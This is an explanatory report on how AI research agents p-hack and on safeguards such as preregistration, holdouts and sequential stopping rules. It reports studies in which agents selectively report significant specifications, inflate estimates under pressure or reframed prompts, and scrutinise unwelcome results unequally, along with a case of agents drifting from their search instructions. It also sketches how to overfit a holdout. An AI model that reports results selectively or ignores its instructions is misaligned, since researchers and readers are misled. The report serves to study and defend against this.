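An agent can raise its false positive rate even if it runs only one test. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent studies whether a minimum wage affects employment and can look at teenagers or at adults. It inspects the data, sees a larger change among teenagers and tests only them. If the minimum wage affected neither group and the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the chance of a significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, the same as if the agent had run both tests and kept the better one. The agent has discarded no results and may sincerely believe that teenagers were the obvious group to study.

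Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An agent that fixed one analysis beforehand would have reported one about 5% of the time. The request invited the agents to search for a result, so these rates do not show how the same agents would handle a narrow question.

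To measure selection in a particular case, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis again. They define a selection multiplier

λ = P(agent picks the analysis | its p-value is at least as small as the one reported) / P(agent picks the analysis).

The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ, which is 1 if the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the results. With λ = 2, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06 and is no longer significant. The method works only if the agent picks the same analysis reasonably often, which it may not do when given an instruction as open as "find me something interesting".

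The measured behaviour varied between models. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same analysis each time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but this was evidently not enough, because it still chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when that analysis was significant.

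### How the wording of a request changes the search

Agents recognise some requests for p-hacking. Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political-science papers that had found little or no effect. They ran 640 sessions with eight prompts, which combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find something significant. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises the results: the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and when a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct.

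Neither agent refused when the prompt instead described the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. Both systematically tried alternative specifications, meaning complete sets of choices about variables, sample and model, and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was greater where the research design left more room for choice.

The agents seem to have objected much more to the stated purpose of the search than to the search itself. This is a weakness in any stated rule against p-hacking, because careful researchers also try alternative specifications to check a result. P-hacking differs from such checks in whether the researcher reports all the specifications or only the best one.

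*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes how an agent could produce misleading evidence in ordinary work. An agent reruns the code of a published paper and gets an effect of 0.12 (p = 0.08), where the paper reports 0.18 (p = 0.03). The agent should report the difference. But if a researcher has asked it to try "alternative defensible approaches" and choose the one closest to the original, it will probably find a specification that matches. The published paper will then look as if it had passed an independent check, even if neither the researcher nor the agent wanted a false result.

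*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports the largest experiment on prompt wording, with 4,946 analyses from four models on three datasets. The quantity to estimate was fixed, so any differences came from later choices such as which variables to control for. Some prompts only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Others told the agent to look for specifications that supported it, and the strongest openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the strongest prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The prompts that only stated an expectation had a modest effect.

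An AI auditor screened every run for invalid methods and rejected a third of them. It rejected many more when the prompt applied pressure. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 5% with a neutral prompt to 48% with the strongest one. Even among the analyses that the auditor approved, the conclusions shifted with the prompt. Screening out invalid methods therefore solves only part of the problem, because an agent's choice among valid methods can still affect its conclusions. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents.

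### The same estimates with a different verdict

An agent also has to turn its estimates into a claim. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, treat this step as separate from the design of the analysis. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had tested the same hypothesis on the same data. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, reports that a prompt asking for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's conclusions without a comparable change in its estimates. The prompt had little effect on Codex.

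A verdict can move easily because one project yields many estimates. Claude Code's written plans implied about 20 models per run, but it fitted 53 on average. Codex planned about 19 and fitted 18. With each run weighted equally, 77% of Claude Code's estimates were compatible with no effect, 19% were significantly negative and 4% were significantly positive. An agent can cite these estimates accurately and describe them either as weak support for the hypothesis or as a failure to support it. A decision rule removes most of that freedom, provided the agent writes it before seeing the estimates and then applies it. For example, the rule could be that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six main estimates are negative and significant.

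Balani and Panda tested this last step on its own. They gave a language model a finished summary of results, with no analysis left to do, and varied only the instruction. When the summary described a genuine effect and they demanded brutal criticism, the model wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. With a neutral instruction it never did. When the study was too small to settle the question and they told the model to look for signs of significance, all 30 responses were wrong. Unexpectedly, most of them declined to claim an effect but presented the result as clear evidence that there was none, which the small sample could not support either.

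Another AI model scored these responses, and the second group depends on a fine distinction that a human judge might have drawn differently. The first result is harder to dismiss, and it means that telling an agent to be as harsh as possible on its own findings is not a neutral safeguard. Under that instruction, agents that already abandon their best ideas after a small test, as those in the shadow evaluations did, might also abandon real effects. However, when a confounding factor explained the apparent effect, none of the 120 responses got the facts wrong under any instruction.

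### How sound analyses add up to a misleading picture

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief but did not tell them to confirm it. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a position, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for the welfare state, and the same request to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, able to see all its earlier results, and chose one of the 100 models as its final report. The study ran 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs on four questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

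On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human teams whose views were on record. Pro- and anti-immigration teams had estimated how a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population affects attitudes, and their estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents reproduced 72% of this gap. When they shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes, the gap shrank but remained, so the agents' choices were enough to produce opposite conclusions from noise.

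Most of these analyses looked sound. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final reports (86%). Human experts checked 40 of the reports, and for 31 of those (78%), at least two of three experts found no such error. The experts agreed only weakly with one another and saw a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published article, so a pass means that nothing was obviously wrong.

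The choice of how to measure immigration shows how agents on both sides could pass review. A researcher can measure it as a stock, the immigrants already living in a country, or as a flow, those who arrive in a given period. Both are reasonable. In this dataset, specifications that used the stock tended towards negative conclusions, and those that used the flow tended towards positive ones. The odds of using the flow were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents. A reviewer who sees a report based on the flow has no grounds to object to it, because the fault lies in how the agent came to prefer that measure, which the report does not show.

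The agents also scrutinised results unequally. Two agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same small negative estimates from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, so it added controls. Adding controls was sensible, but doing so only after unwelcome results biases the outcome. In the running example, an agent that looks for bugs only when the new method loses would bias the comparison in the same way.

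Miao and colleagues pooled all 4,392 specifications that passed review and found that the middle 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The interval printed in a paper accounts for sampling error but not for this larger uncertainty from the choice of analysis. An agent misleads readers when it reports one estimate from the range as though there had been no others. It could remove much of the harm by reporting the whole range, since each agent run costs only about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes.

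These results conflict with some of the evidence on wording. Alizadeh and colleagues found that giving agents a prior belief didn't change estimates or verdicts much, and Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect. A likely reason is that Miao and colleagues' agents had to search through 100 models and keep one, so a mild preference could affect the result at many points. Newer AI models may also be harder to steer. Gunsilius and colleagues write that the latest generation appears robust to assigned personas. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, with no persona, found significance in more than half of their datasets with no real effect, so resistance to personas doesn't stop agents from selecting among results.

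It is also unclear how much several agents would help if each analysed the data once. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested the same six hypotheses about a stock-market fund and differed substantially in their choice of measure. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) reports that AI models repeating a study done by 164 human teams concentrated on a narrow set of choices. When agents tend to choose the same method, twenty runs provide much less evidence than twenty independent analyses would, and their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies rather than the data.

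### What the notes pass on

In Miao and colleagues' experiment, agents with opposite beliefs produced nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds, as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when each agent chose its final report. A small early preference can therefore grow as an agent works from its own record. These agents kept their full history, so the experiment does not show whether replacing that history with a summary between sessions would strengthen or weaken the effect.

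A summary that omits the number of attempts also misleads the agent in later sessions. Suppose the geometry lead in session 3 of the running example had a p-value of 0.02. If the notes record that geometry was one of ten groups tested, the agent in session 4 can apply a Bonferroni correction, compare 0.02 with a threshold of 0.005 and call the result a lead worth testing on new runs. If the notes record only "clear lead in geometry, p = 0.02", the agent will compare it with 0.05 and report a discovery. The agent in session 3 may have left out the other nine groups only because it saw nothing of interest in them, and the agent in session 4 will have done its statistics correctly on what it was told.

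## Fixing the analysis before the data can be seen

A Bonferroni correction works only if the agent knows how many analyses to count. Preregistration removes the need to count them. The researcher files a dated, unalterable plan of hypotheses and analysis before anyone can see the data, and readers treat only the planned analysis as a test.

The plan sets out the hypothesis, the variables and how to measure them, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical analysis. A public registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, dates and locks the plan. The researcher then collects the data, runs the planned analysis and reports the result whatever it is. The paper can include other analyses if it labels them as exploratory, and it should list every departure from the plan.

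A registered report adds peer review before the data exist. Pick, Takola and colleagues describe two stages in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Researchers first submit only their introduction and methods, while reviewers can still correct the design. If the journal accepts these, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers carry out the study as agreed. Reviewers later check the finished manuscript against the plan. Because publication no longer depends on the results, this removes much of the incentive to find something significant, which remains if researchers only lock their plan.

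### What registration achieved among people

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) reviewed 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure of success. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered their outcomes in advance.

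Because registration and date coincide completely, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin think tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They also think industry funding is an unlikely cause, because industry supported nearly all the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add, and they do not claim that registration caused the drop. Another possible explanation is that the later trials measured different outcomes. In Kaplan and Irvin's lists, 10 of the 17 earlier successes concerned measures such as artery thickness, blood pressure or weight, whereas 21 of the 25 later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, which are harder to change.

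The later group provides the best evidence that registration played some part. Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported success in almost half of the trials.

Psychology shows a similar gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Selective publication and p-hacking could each produce this difference. Suppose 44% of the hypotheses would be supported without p-hacking. If nobody p-hacked and journals published every positive result, they would reach 96% by publishing only about one in 30 negative results.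 If journals published everything, researchers would have to turn 93% of their negative results into positive ones. Both probably contribute, and a plan fixed in advance restrains only p-hacking. Researchers also choose the format, and the gap may partly reflect a preference for using registered reports for replications or risky hypotheses.

That last objection is weaker in parapsychology, where most scientists expect no true effects in either kind of paper. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that an early form of registered report in that field also contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

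The evidence for preregistration without the promise of publication is weaker. Pick and colleagues cite only one comparison that separated ordinary preregistrations from registered reports, and it found about the same share of positive results with and without a plan. Two earlier comparisons, summarised in *Preregistration in practice*, found a smaller share of positive results in preregistered psychology studies than in others (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both counted registered reports as preregistered.

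The plan's level of detail may explain some of this. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. Many registrations had no such plan, or one too vague to restrict what the researchers did with the data. An agent that registers only "compare the two methods on the benchmark" has likewise committed to very little.

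### Departures that nobody mentions

Even a detailed plan has little effect if the researchers ignore it and nobody compares it with the paper. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made that comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and found discrepancies in 58. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. These figures cover only undeclared changes, because the team counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it.

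They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five rejected every letter they received. Checking a trial took between one and seven hours, so few readers would do it themselves.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, studied the first articles in *Psychological Science* to carry a badge for preregistration. They could not use 11 of the 38 plans because the final plan was hard to identify or lacked basic details such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the other 27 studies, two followed their plan completely and one disclosed every departure. The remaining 24 had at least one departure that the article did not fully disclose, most often in the analysis or the rules for excluding data. Some of these departures were trivial and some may have been improvements, but readers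 who trusted the badge would not have known about them.

### What a plan cannot repair

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that a test's value depends on how well its statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that preregistering does not improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead to better theories.

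Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, object that reformers recommend rules, such as never using data twice, without proving when they hold. They also show that a wrong analysis can reliably give the same wrong answer. In one simulated example, an outcome rises by 20 units for each unit of some variable, but the researcher measures that variable with error and fits an ordinary regression. With 100 observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 12.4, and preregistering the regression would not bring the estimate closer to 20.

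Nosek, Beck and colleagues (2019) had already argued more modestly, in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, that a plan reduces flexibility that researchers do not notice, which helps them and their readers judge how far to trust a finding. In his lecture slides, Lakens (2025), a coauthor of the study of registered reports, endorses the complaint that most critics of preregistration raise points that others have fully addressed. He adds that some critics oppose it for opposite reasons.

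The critics are right that a plan does not make a test good. In the running example, a plan cannot help if the benchmark rewards memory instead of reasoning, or if the agent tuned the baseline carelessly. But a plan does address the error rate. If an agent commits to one valid analysis and reports it, the chance of a false positive is 5%, however weak the theory. The selection multiplier of Gunsilius and colleagues can sometimes correct for choosing the analysis later, but a plan is much simpler.

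### When the agent can run the study first

Preregistration protects a heart trial partly because the trial takes years, so the investigators cannot run it, look at the result, write a matching plan and run it again. An agent may be able to do all of this in an afternoon. In the running example, it could complete the 40 pairs, find the lead in geometry, file a plan to test geometry and repeat the runs with the same seeds. The registry would then show a plan dated before the published runs, and those runs would follow it exactly.

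In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that the danger depends on how easily a study can be repeated and how many defensible ways there are to do it. Experiments that use AI agents as subjects are quick and cheap to repeat, unlike experiments on people, and allow many more choices than machine-learning benchmarks, which have a fixed test set and metric. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, a researcher could conclude that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

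A dated plan means little unless readers know what the agent ran before filing it. Researchers using Vaccaro's template are asked to report this history, including how many prompts they tried and which models they used in development. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have chosen the one that gave the expected pattern, though trying them is not misconduct. For a research agent, the harness should supply this history.

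Bisht and colleagues propose a central repository where agents would register each hypothesis through an automatic call before any simulation or laboratory test begins. Registration would then take almost no effort, and avoiding it would take a deliberate act. A harness could enforce registration by refusing to launch a job without a registered plan. This would still not help with data the agent already has, such as a public dataset on its disk. In that case, the final test has to use data the agent could not have seen when it filed the plan, either because the data did not yet exist or because someone else was holding it.

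### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Many researchers now use language models to take measurements, for instance by classifying thousands of texts. If they dislike the result, they can reword the prompt and try again. To stop this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers use current models to choose the prompt, settings and analysis, then register them with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply. When the first qualifying model comes out, the researchers run the registered analysis on it as the confirmatory test.

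Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions with known answers. In the first, a model classifies 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, as human-written or AI-generated, so the true share of AI reviews is presumably zero. In the second, the model reads 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decides which day had fewer calories. No diet or other intervention came between the two days, so the second day should be lower about half the time. They counted a hack as successful if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They used 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, sampling settings and whether the model saw items singly or in batches.

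On the reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration produced a false result. In 17 of these (73.9%), the same configuration did not produce one on the next model. On the diaries, the protocol blocked 32 of 44 hacks (72.7%). The samples are small, and the 95% intervals are about 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries.

The team also preregistered its own experiment on 25 March 2026. Grok 4.20 became the first eligible model six days later. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

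On the diaries, the commitment worked better than 72.7% suggests. The threshold is lenient, since a model that guessed at random would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and 24% of all valid combinations reached it. In 27% of cases, a configuration that had hacked one model also hacked the next, hardly more often than any other configuration did, so searching for a favourable configuration had gained the researcher almost nothing. On the reviews, 12% of all combinations reached the threshold but 26% of the earlier hacks did so again, so some configurations seem to have had a lasting bias. A dishonest researcher could look for those, but in simulations of two such strategies the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

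Waiting for a newer model is not enough without registering the analysis first. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that gave a false result, and a researcher who was free to search would have found it. For a randomly chosen day in the period studied, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days. The protocol also detected true effects about as often as a second measurement with the same model did.

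A researcher could still file many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo. An agent working inside an AI company may also have access to the next model before its release. The method helps only when the choice of model affects the data. It wouldn't help an agent analysing a fixed table of wages and employment, because the numbers would be the same with a new model. In the running example, though, the agent could register the geometry hypothesis and test the training method on the next open-weight model of a stated size.

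### A free search with a final test

Another solution is to let the agent search without limit but hold back some data for a final test. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) describes such a system, built at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from four files. The first contains the researcher's instructions. The second is the evaluator, a program that scores each attempt on fixed data and that the agent may not change. The third is a script, the only file the agent may edit. The fourth is a log of every attempt, with its score and whether it was kept, was discarded or crashed. The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator, records the result and keeps the change only if the score improves.

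Shin asked agents to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A simple average of such forecasts is known to be hard to beat. Claude Opus 4.6 made 661 attempts in three separate searches, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the holdout data, which covered 2017 to 2025, only after the searches ended, and then scored the final rules on it. The table gives each rule's forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means the rule beat the average.

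| Search | Attempts | Data used in the search | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Two of the three rules still beat the simple average, though by much less than before. This is weak evidence, because the holdout has only 36 quarters and neither improvement is statistically significant. The search went too far with the third rule. An earlier version roughly matched the simple average on the holdout, at 1.005, but later refinements made its holdout score worse while improving its score on the old data.

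The agents did not follow all their instructions. Shin had told them to tune one method and not to combine it with others, although the same instruction file encouraged them to combine near-misses and try more radical ideas if they got stuck. All three searches drifted from pure tuning, and the second ended with a quite different rule that ranked the forecasters by their past errors. The log shows when each search changed direction, which the final scores alone would not have revealed.

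The budget of about 200 attempts was also not strictly enforced. The program around the agent checked the count only before starting a new session, so a session already under way could exceed the budget. The limit on which files the agent may edit is easier to enforce, because a program can detect a change to any other file and reject the attempt.

An agent may know something about the holdout even if the data is kept out of its folder. Opus 4.6 may have learned about growth after 2016 from its training data, and an agent with internet access could download the figures. Shin suggests cutting off internet access during the search, and regards the holdout as a guardrail rather than proof.

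### How a holdout wears out

Shin's protocol allows the researcher to score the holdout only once. Each score reveals a little about the chance patterns in that data, and an agent can build on what it learns without seeing the data.

Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers come from coin flips, so no method can be expected to score above 50%. An agent submits 100 sets of random answers and sees the score for each. If it reports only the best set, its accuracy will be about 54%. It can report a higher score by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then taking a majority vote of all 100 sets on each question. The result will score about 60% on this holdout but still about 50% on new questions. With 1,000 submissions, the vote would score about 79% on the holdout. An agent does something similar, probably without intending to, when it keeps every change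 that raises its holdout score.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" that can be used many more times than an ordinary holdout before its scores become unreliable. The agent sends each method to a gatekeeper program, which scores it on both the search data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the gatekeeper returns only the search score, which the agent could have worked out itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold comparison, so that the agent learns less from which score it receives. When the budget runs out, the gatekeeper stops returning scores.

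For example, with a threshold of 2 points, a method that scores 74% on the search data and 73.5% on the holdout would normally get back 74% and use none of the budget. One that scores 74% and 68% would get back roughly 68% and use one unit. The budget therefore limits how often the agent finds out that it has overfitted, and queries that reveal no overfitting normally use none of it. The mathematical guarantee needs many independent examples, so this would not help much with Shin's 36 quarters.

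In a project that spans several sessions, the harness has to run the gatekeeper and keep the count. Otherwise, an agent that has lost its history in a compaction may treat a used holdout as fresh. Other projects that use the same holdout must share the budget if their results can reach the agent.

### A plan for the running example

The laboratory could ask its agent to register the following plan before session 1.

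| Part of the plan | What the agent registers |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new method gives higher accuracy than the baseline on the whole benchmark |
| Runs | 40 pairs with listed seeds; the harness releases no accuracy figures until all 40 are complete |
| Settings | Fixed for both methods after equal tuning on separate questions |
| Measure | Share of all questions answered correctly at the end of training, using a named version of the scoring program |
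| Exclusions | A pair drops out only if one of its runs crashes twice; the paper lists every such pair |
| Analysis | Two-sided paired t-test at the 5% level |
| Conclusion | "Better" or "worse" if the difference is significant; otherwise "no clear difference", with the confidence interval |
| Other analyses | Exploratory, including any comparison by group of tasks |
| History | All runs and variants tried before filing, taken from the harness's records |

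With a standard deviation of 2 points, the average lead must be at least about 0.64 points to count as significant. If the true lead is 0.8 points, the test will detect it about 70% of the time. The agent should record this detection rate as well, so that it doesn't present a nonsignificant result in a later session as proof that the method has no effect.

The plan could include an early check for bugs that keeps the results hidden. After the third pair, the harness would show the agent the training curves with the method names removed. The agent could then find most faults without knowing which method was ahead, unless it could identify the methods from their curves. It would also have less chance to search for bugs only when the new method is losing.

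A second registered test, on new pairs, would show whether the geometry lead from session 3 came from luck in training. Because every pair answers the same geometry questions from the benchmark, the test would not show whether the lead depends on those particular questions. To test that, the laboratory would need to hold back some geometry questions.

### Recording a legitimate change

Some plans have to change, and a good amendment lets readers see how. One study that Claesen and colleagues examined planned to test 80 children but accidentally recruited 81. The article gave both numbers and explained the mistake. Another study excluded four participants who had clearly not followed the instructions, although its plan had no rule for this. The authors separated these exclusions from the planned ones and reported that including the four would not have changed any result.

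An agent can do the same by adding a dated entry and leaving the original plan unchanged. The entry should give the old rule, the new rule, the reason for the change and the results the agent had seen by then. The harness should fill in those results from its own records.

Suppose that after 25 pairs the agent discovers that the scoring program marks "0.5" as wrong when the listed answer is "1/2". In the amendment, the agent would explain the fault and state that the harness had not yet released any accuracy figures. It would apply the correction to every run of both methods and report the result under both versions of the program in the paper. If the agent had already seen the figures, it should still correct the fault, but it should tell readers that it looked for faults after seeing which method was ahead. And if the conclusion held only under the new scoring, the agent should confirm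 it on new runs.

Switching the main measure from the whole benchmark to geometry after session 3 would not be a legitimate amendment, because the only reason for the switch is the result.

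## Rules for when to stop collecting evidence

Under the plan just described, the agent runs all 40 pairs and sees no accuracy figures until the last one finishes. This is safe but can waste a lot of computing time. If the new method really led by 2 points, ten pairs would usually be enough to show it. An agent that works in sessions also has good reasons to look at its results between them. It can look without misleading anyone if its stopping rule accounts for those looks.

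### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after looking at the results so far. Suppose an agent is comparing two equally good methods. It tests the difference at the 5% level after 10, 20, 30 and 40 pairs, and stops as soon as a test is significant. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the agent has up to four chances to get one, so the overall rate is about 13%. Four independent tests would give a rate of 19%, but these tests overlap because each one includes the earlier pairs.

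In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculations of how repeatedly testing accumulating data raises the false positive rate. With five looks at the data, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 14% of the time. McPherson later brought the problem to doctors in a two-page note, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Ten looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%.

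An agent that keeps collecting data and testing at the 5% level will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated this in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* for surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as two political candidates, with randomised attributes. Testing one non-existent effect after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, gave a false positive in about 35% of simulations. When they extended the simulation to 100 million respondents, the false positive rate passed 90%. A research agent can easily check its results after every run, so it resembles these simulations more than a clinical trial that tests its data five times.

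In the running example, the agent never planned four looks at the data. But if a lead of 2.1 standard errors after session 1 would have made it stop, it was already following an unwritten stopping rule, and its error rate depends on that rule.

### Fixed samples, Wald's test and boundaries

The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size and test once, as in the plan for the running example.

Abraham Wald developed an alternative during the Second World War, the sequential probability ratio test. The researcher names two hypotheses, for example a true lead of 0 and a true lead of 0.8 points. After each observation, the researcher calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. Data collection continues until the ratio rises to an upper limit *A* or falls to a lower limit *B*, where approximately

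*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

Here α is the accepted chance of a false positive and β the accepted chance of missing a real effect. With α = 5% and β = 20%, the limits are 16 and 0.21.

If the standard deviation σ is known, the ratio after *n* pairs with an average lead of *m* is exp[*n*(δ*m* − δ²/2)/σ²], where δ is the lead under the second hypothesis. With δ = 0.8 and σ = 2, the ratio is 2.7 after session 1 and 5.0 after session 2, so the agent should continue. If the average lead stayed at 0.8, the agent would stop at pair 35.

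Factories used the test for quality control during the war, but it never became common in clinical trials. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because the test goes on forever if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses. "Forever" is too strong, since the test always ends eventually. But with a true lead of 0.4 points, the agent would need a little over 30 pairs on average, and roughly three runs in ten would need more than the 40 pairs the laboratory has paid for.

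Group-sequential methods set a maximum sample and a few planned looks at the data, then make the threshold stricter to allow for the repeated looks. The table shows the average lead, in points, that the agent would need at each of four looks, treating the standard deviation of 2 as known.

| Pairs completed | Unadjusted 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.49 | 2.56 |
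| 20 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Pocock's method uses the same p-value threshold at every look, about 0.018 in this example. O'Brien and Fleming's rule starts out very strict and ends close to the ordinary 5% test. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that this rule compares the running total of the differences with a fixed value. Here, the differences must add up to about 25.6 points, whether the agent has run 10 pairs or 40.

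The choice of rule matters most at the last look. With Pocock's rule, an agent that finishes all 40 pairs with a lead of 0.7 points has to report no significant difference, even though a single test of the same data would have found one. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes that many clinicians find this hard to accept. O'Brien and Fleming's rule largely avoids the problem and needs only a slightly larger maximum sample. In simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look with their boundaries raised the maximum from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on the design.

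Both methods assume equally spaced looks, but an agent's session may end after 17 pairs instead of 20. Alpha spending allows for uneven spacing. The plan includes a function that sets how much of the 5% the study may have used by the time it has collected any given share of its data, and the researcher calculates the threshold for each look from the actual share. The timing of looks still must not depend on the results, so an agent may not add one at 22 pairs because the lead nearly crossed the boundary at 20.

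*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and to analyze the results after 25%, 50% and 75% had completed follow-up. At the first analysis, with 174 patients, the rule for stopping required a one-sided p-value below 0.0125. The p-value was 0.004, so the trial stopped. By then it had enrolled 221 patients, and including them all barely changed the estimated benefit.

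### Evidence that stays valid whenever the agent stops

Stopping boundaries and alpha spending still need a planned maximum sample size. But a crash may end an agent's project early, or a researcher may add another 40 pairs because the first results look interesting. In these cases, the agent needs a measure of evidence that is valid whenever data collection stops.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so it can pay $20 or more at most 5% of the time. If it did so more often, those payouts alone would push the average above $20 × 0.05 = $1. In general, when the null is true, the chance of an e-value of 1/α or more is at most α.

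Now suppose that the agent makes a series of bets and stakes all its money each time. After *n* rounds it has

*E*ₙ = *e*₁ × *e*₂ × … × *e*ₙ.

Each bet has to be fair given everything that happened before it, so the average of *e*ₙ given the past must be at most 1 under the null. It follows that

average of *E*ₙ given the past = *E*ₙ₋₁ × (average of *e*ₙ given the past) ≤ *E*ₙ₋₁.

A supermartingale is a sequence that is not expected to rise from one step to the next. This one starts at 1, so its expected value never exceeds 1.

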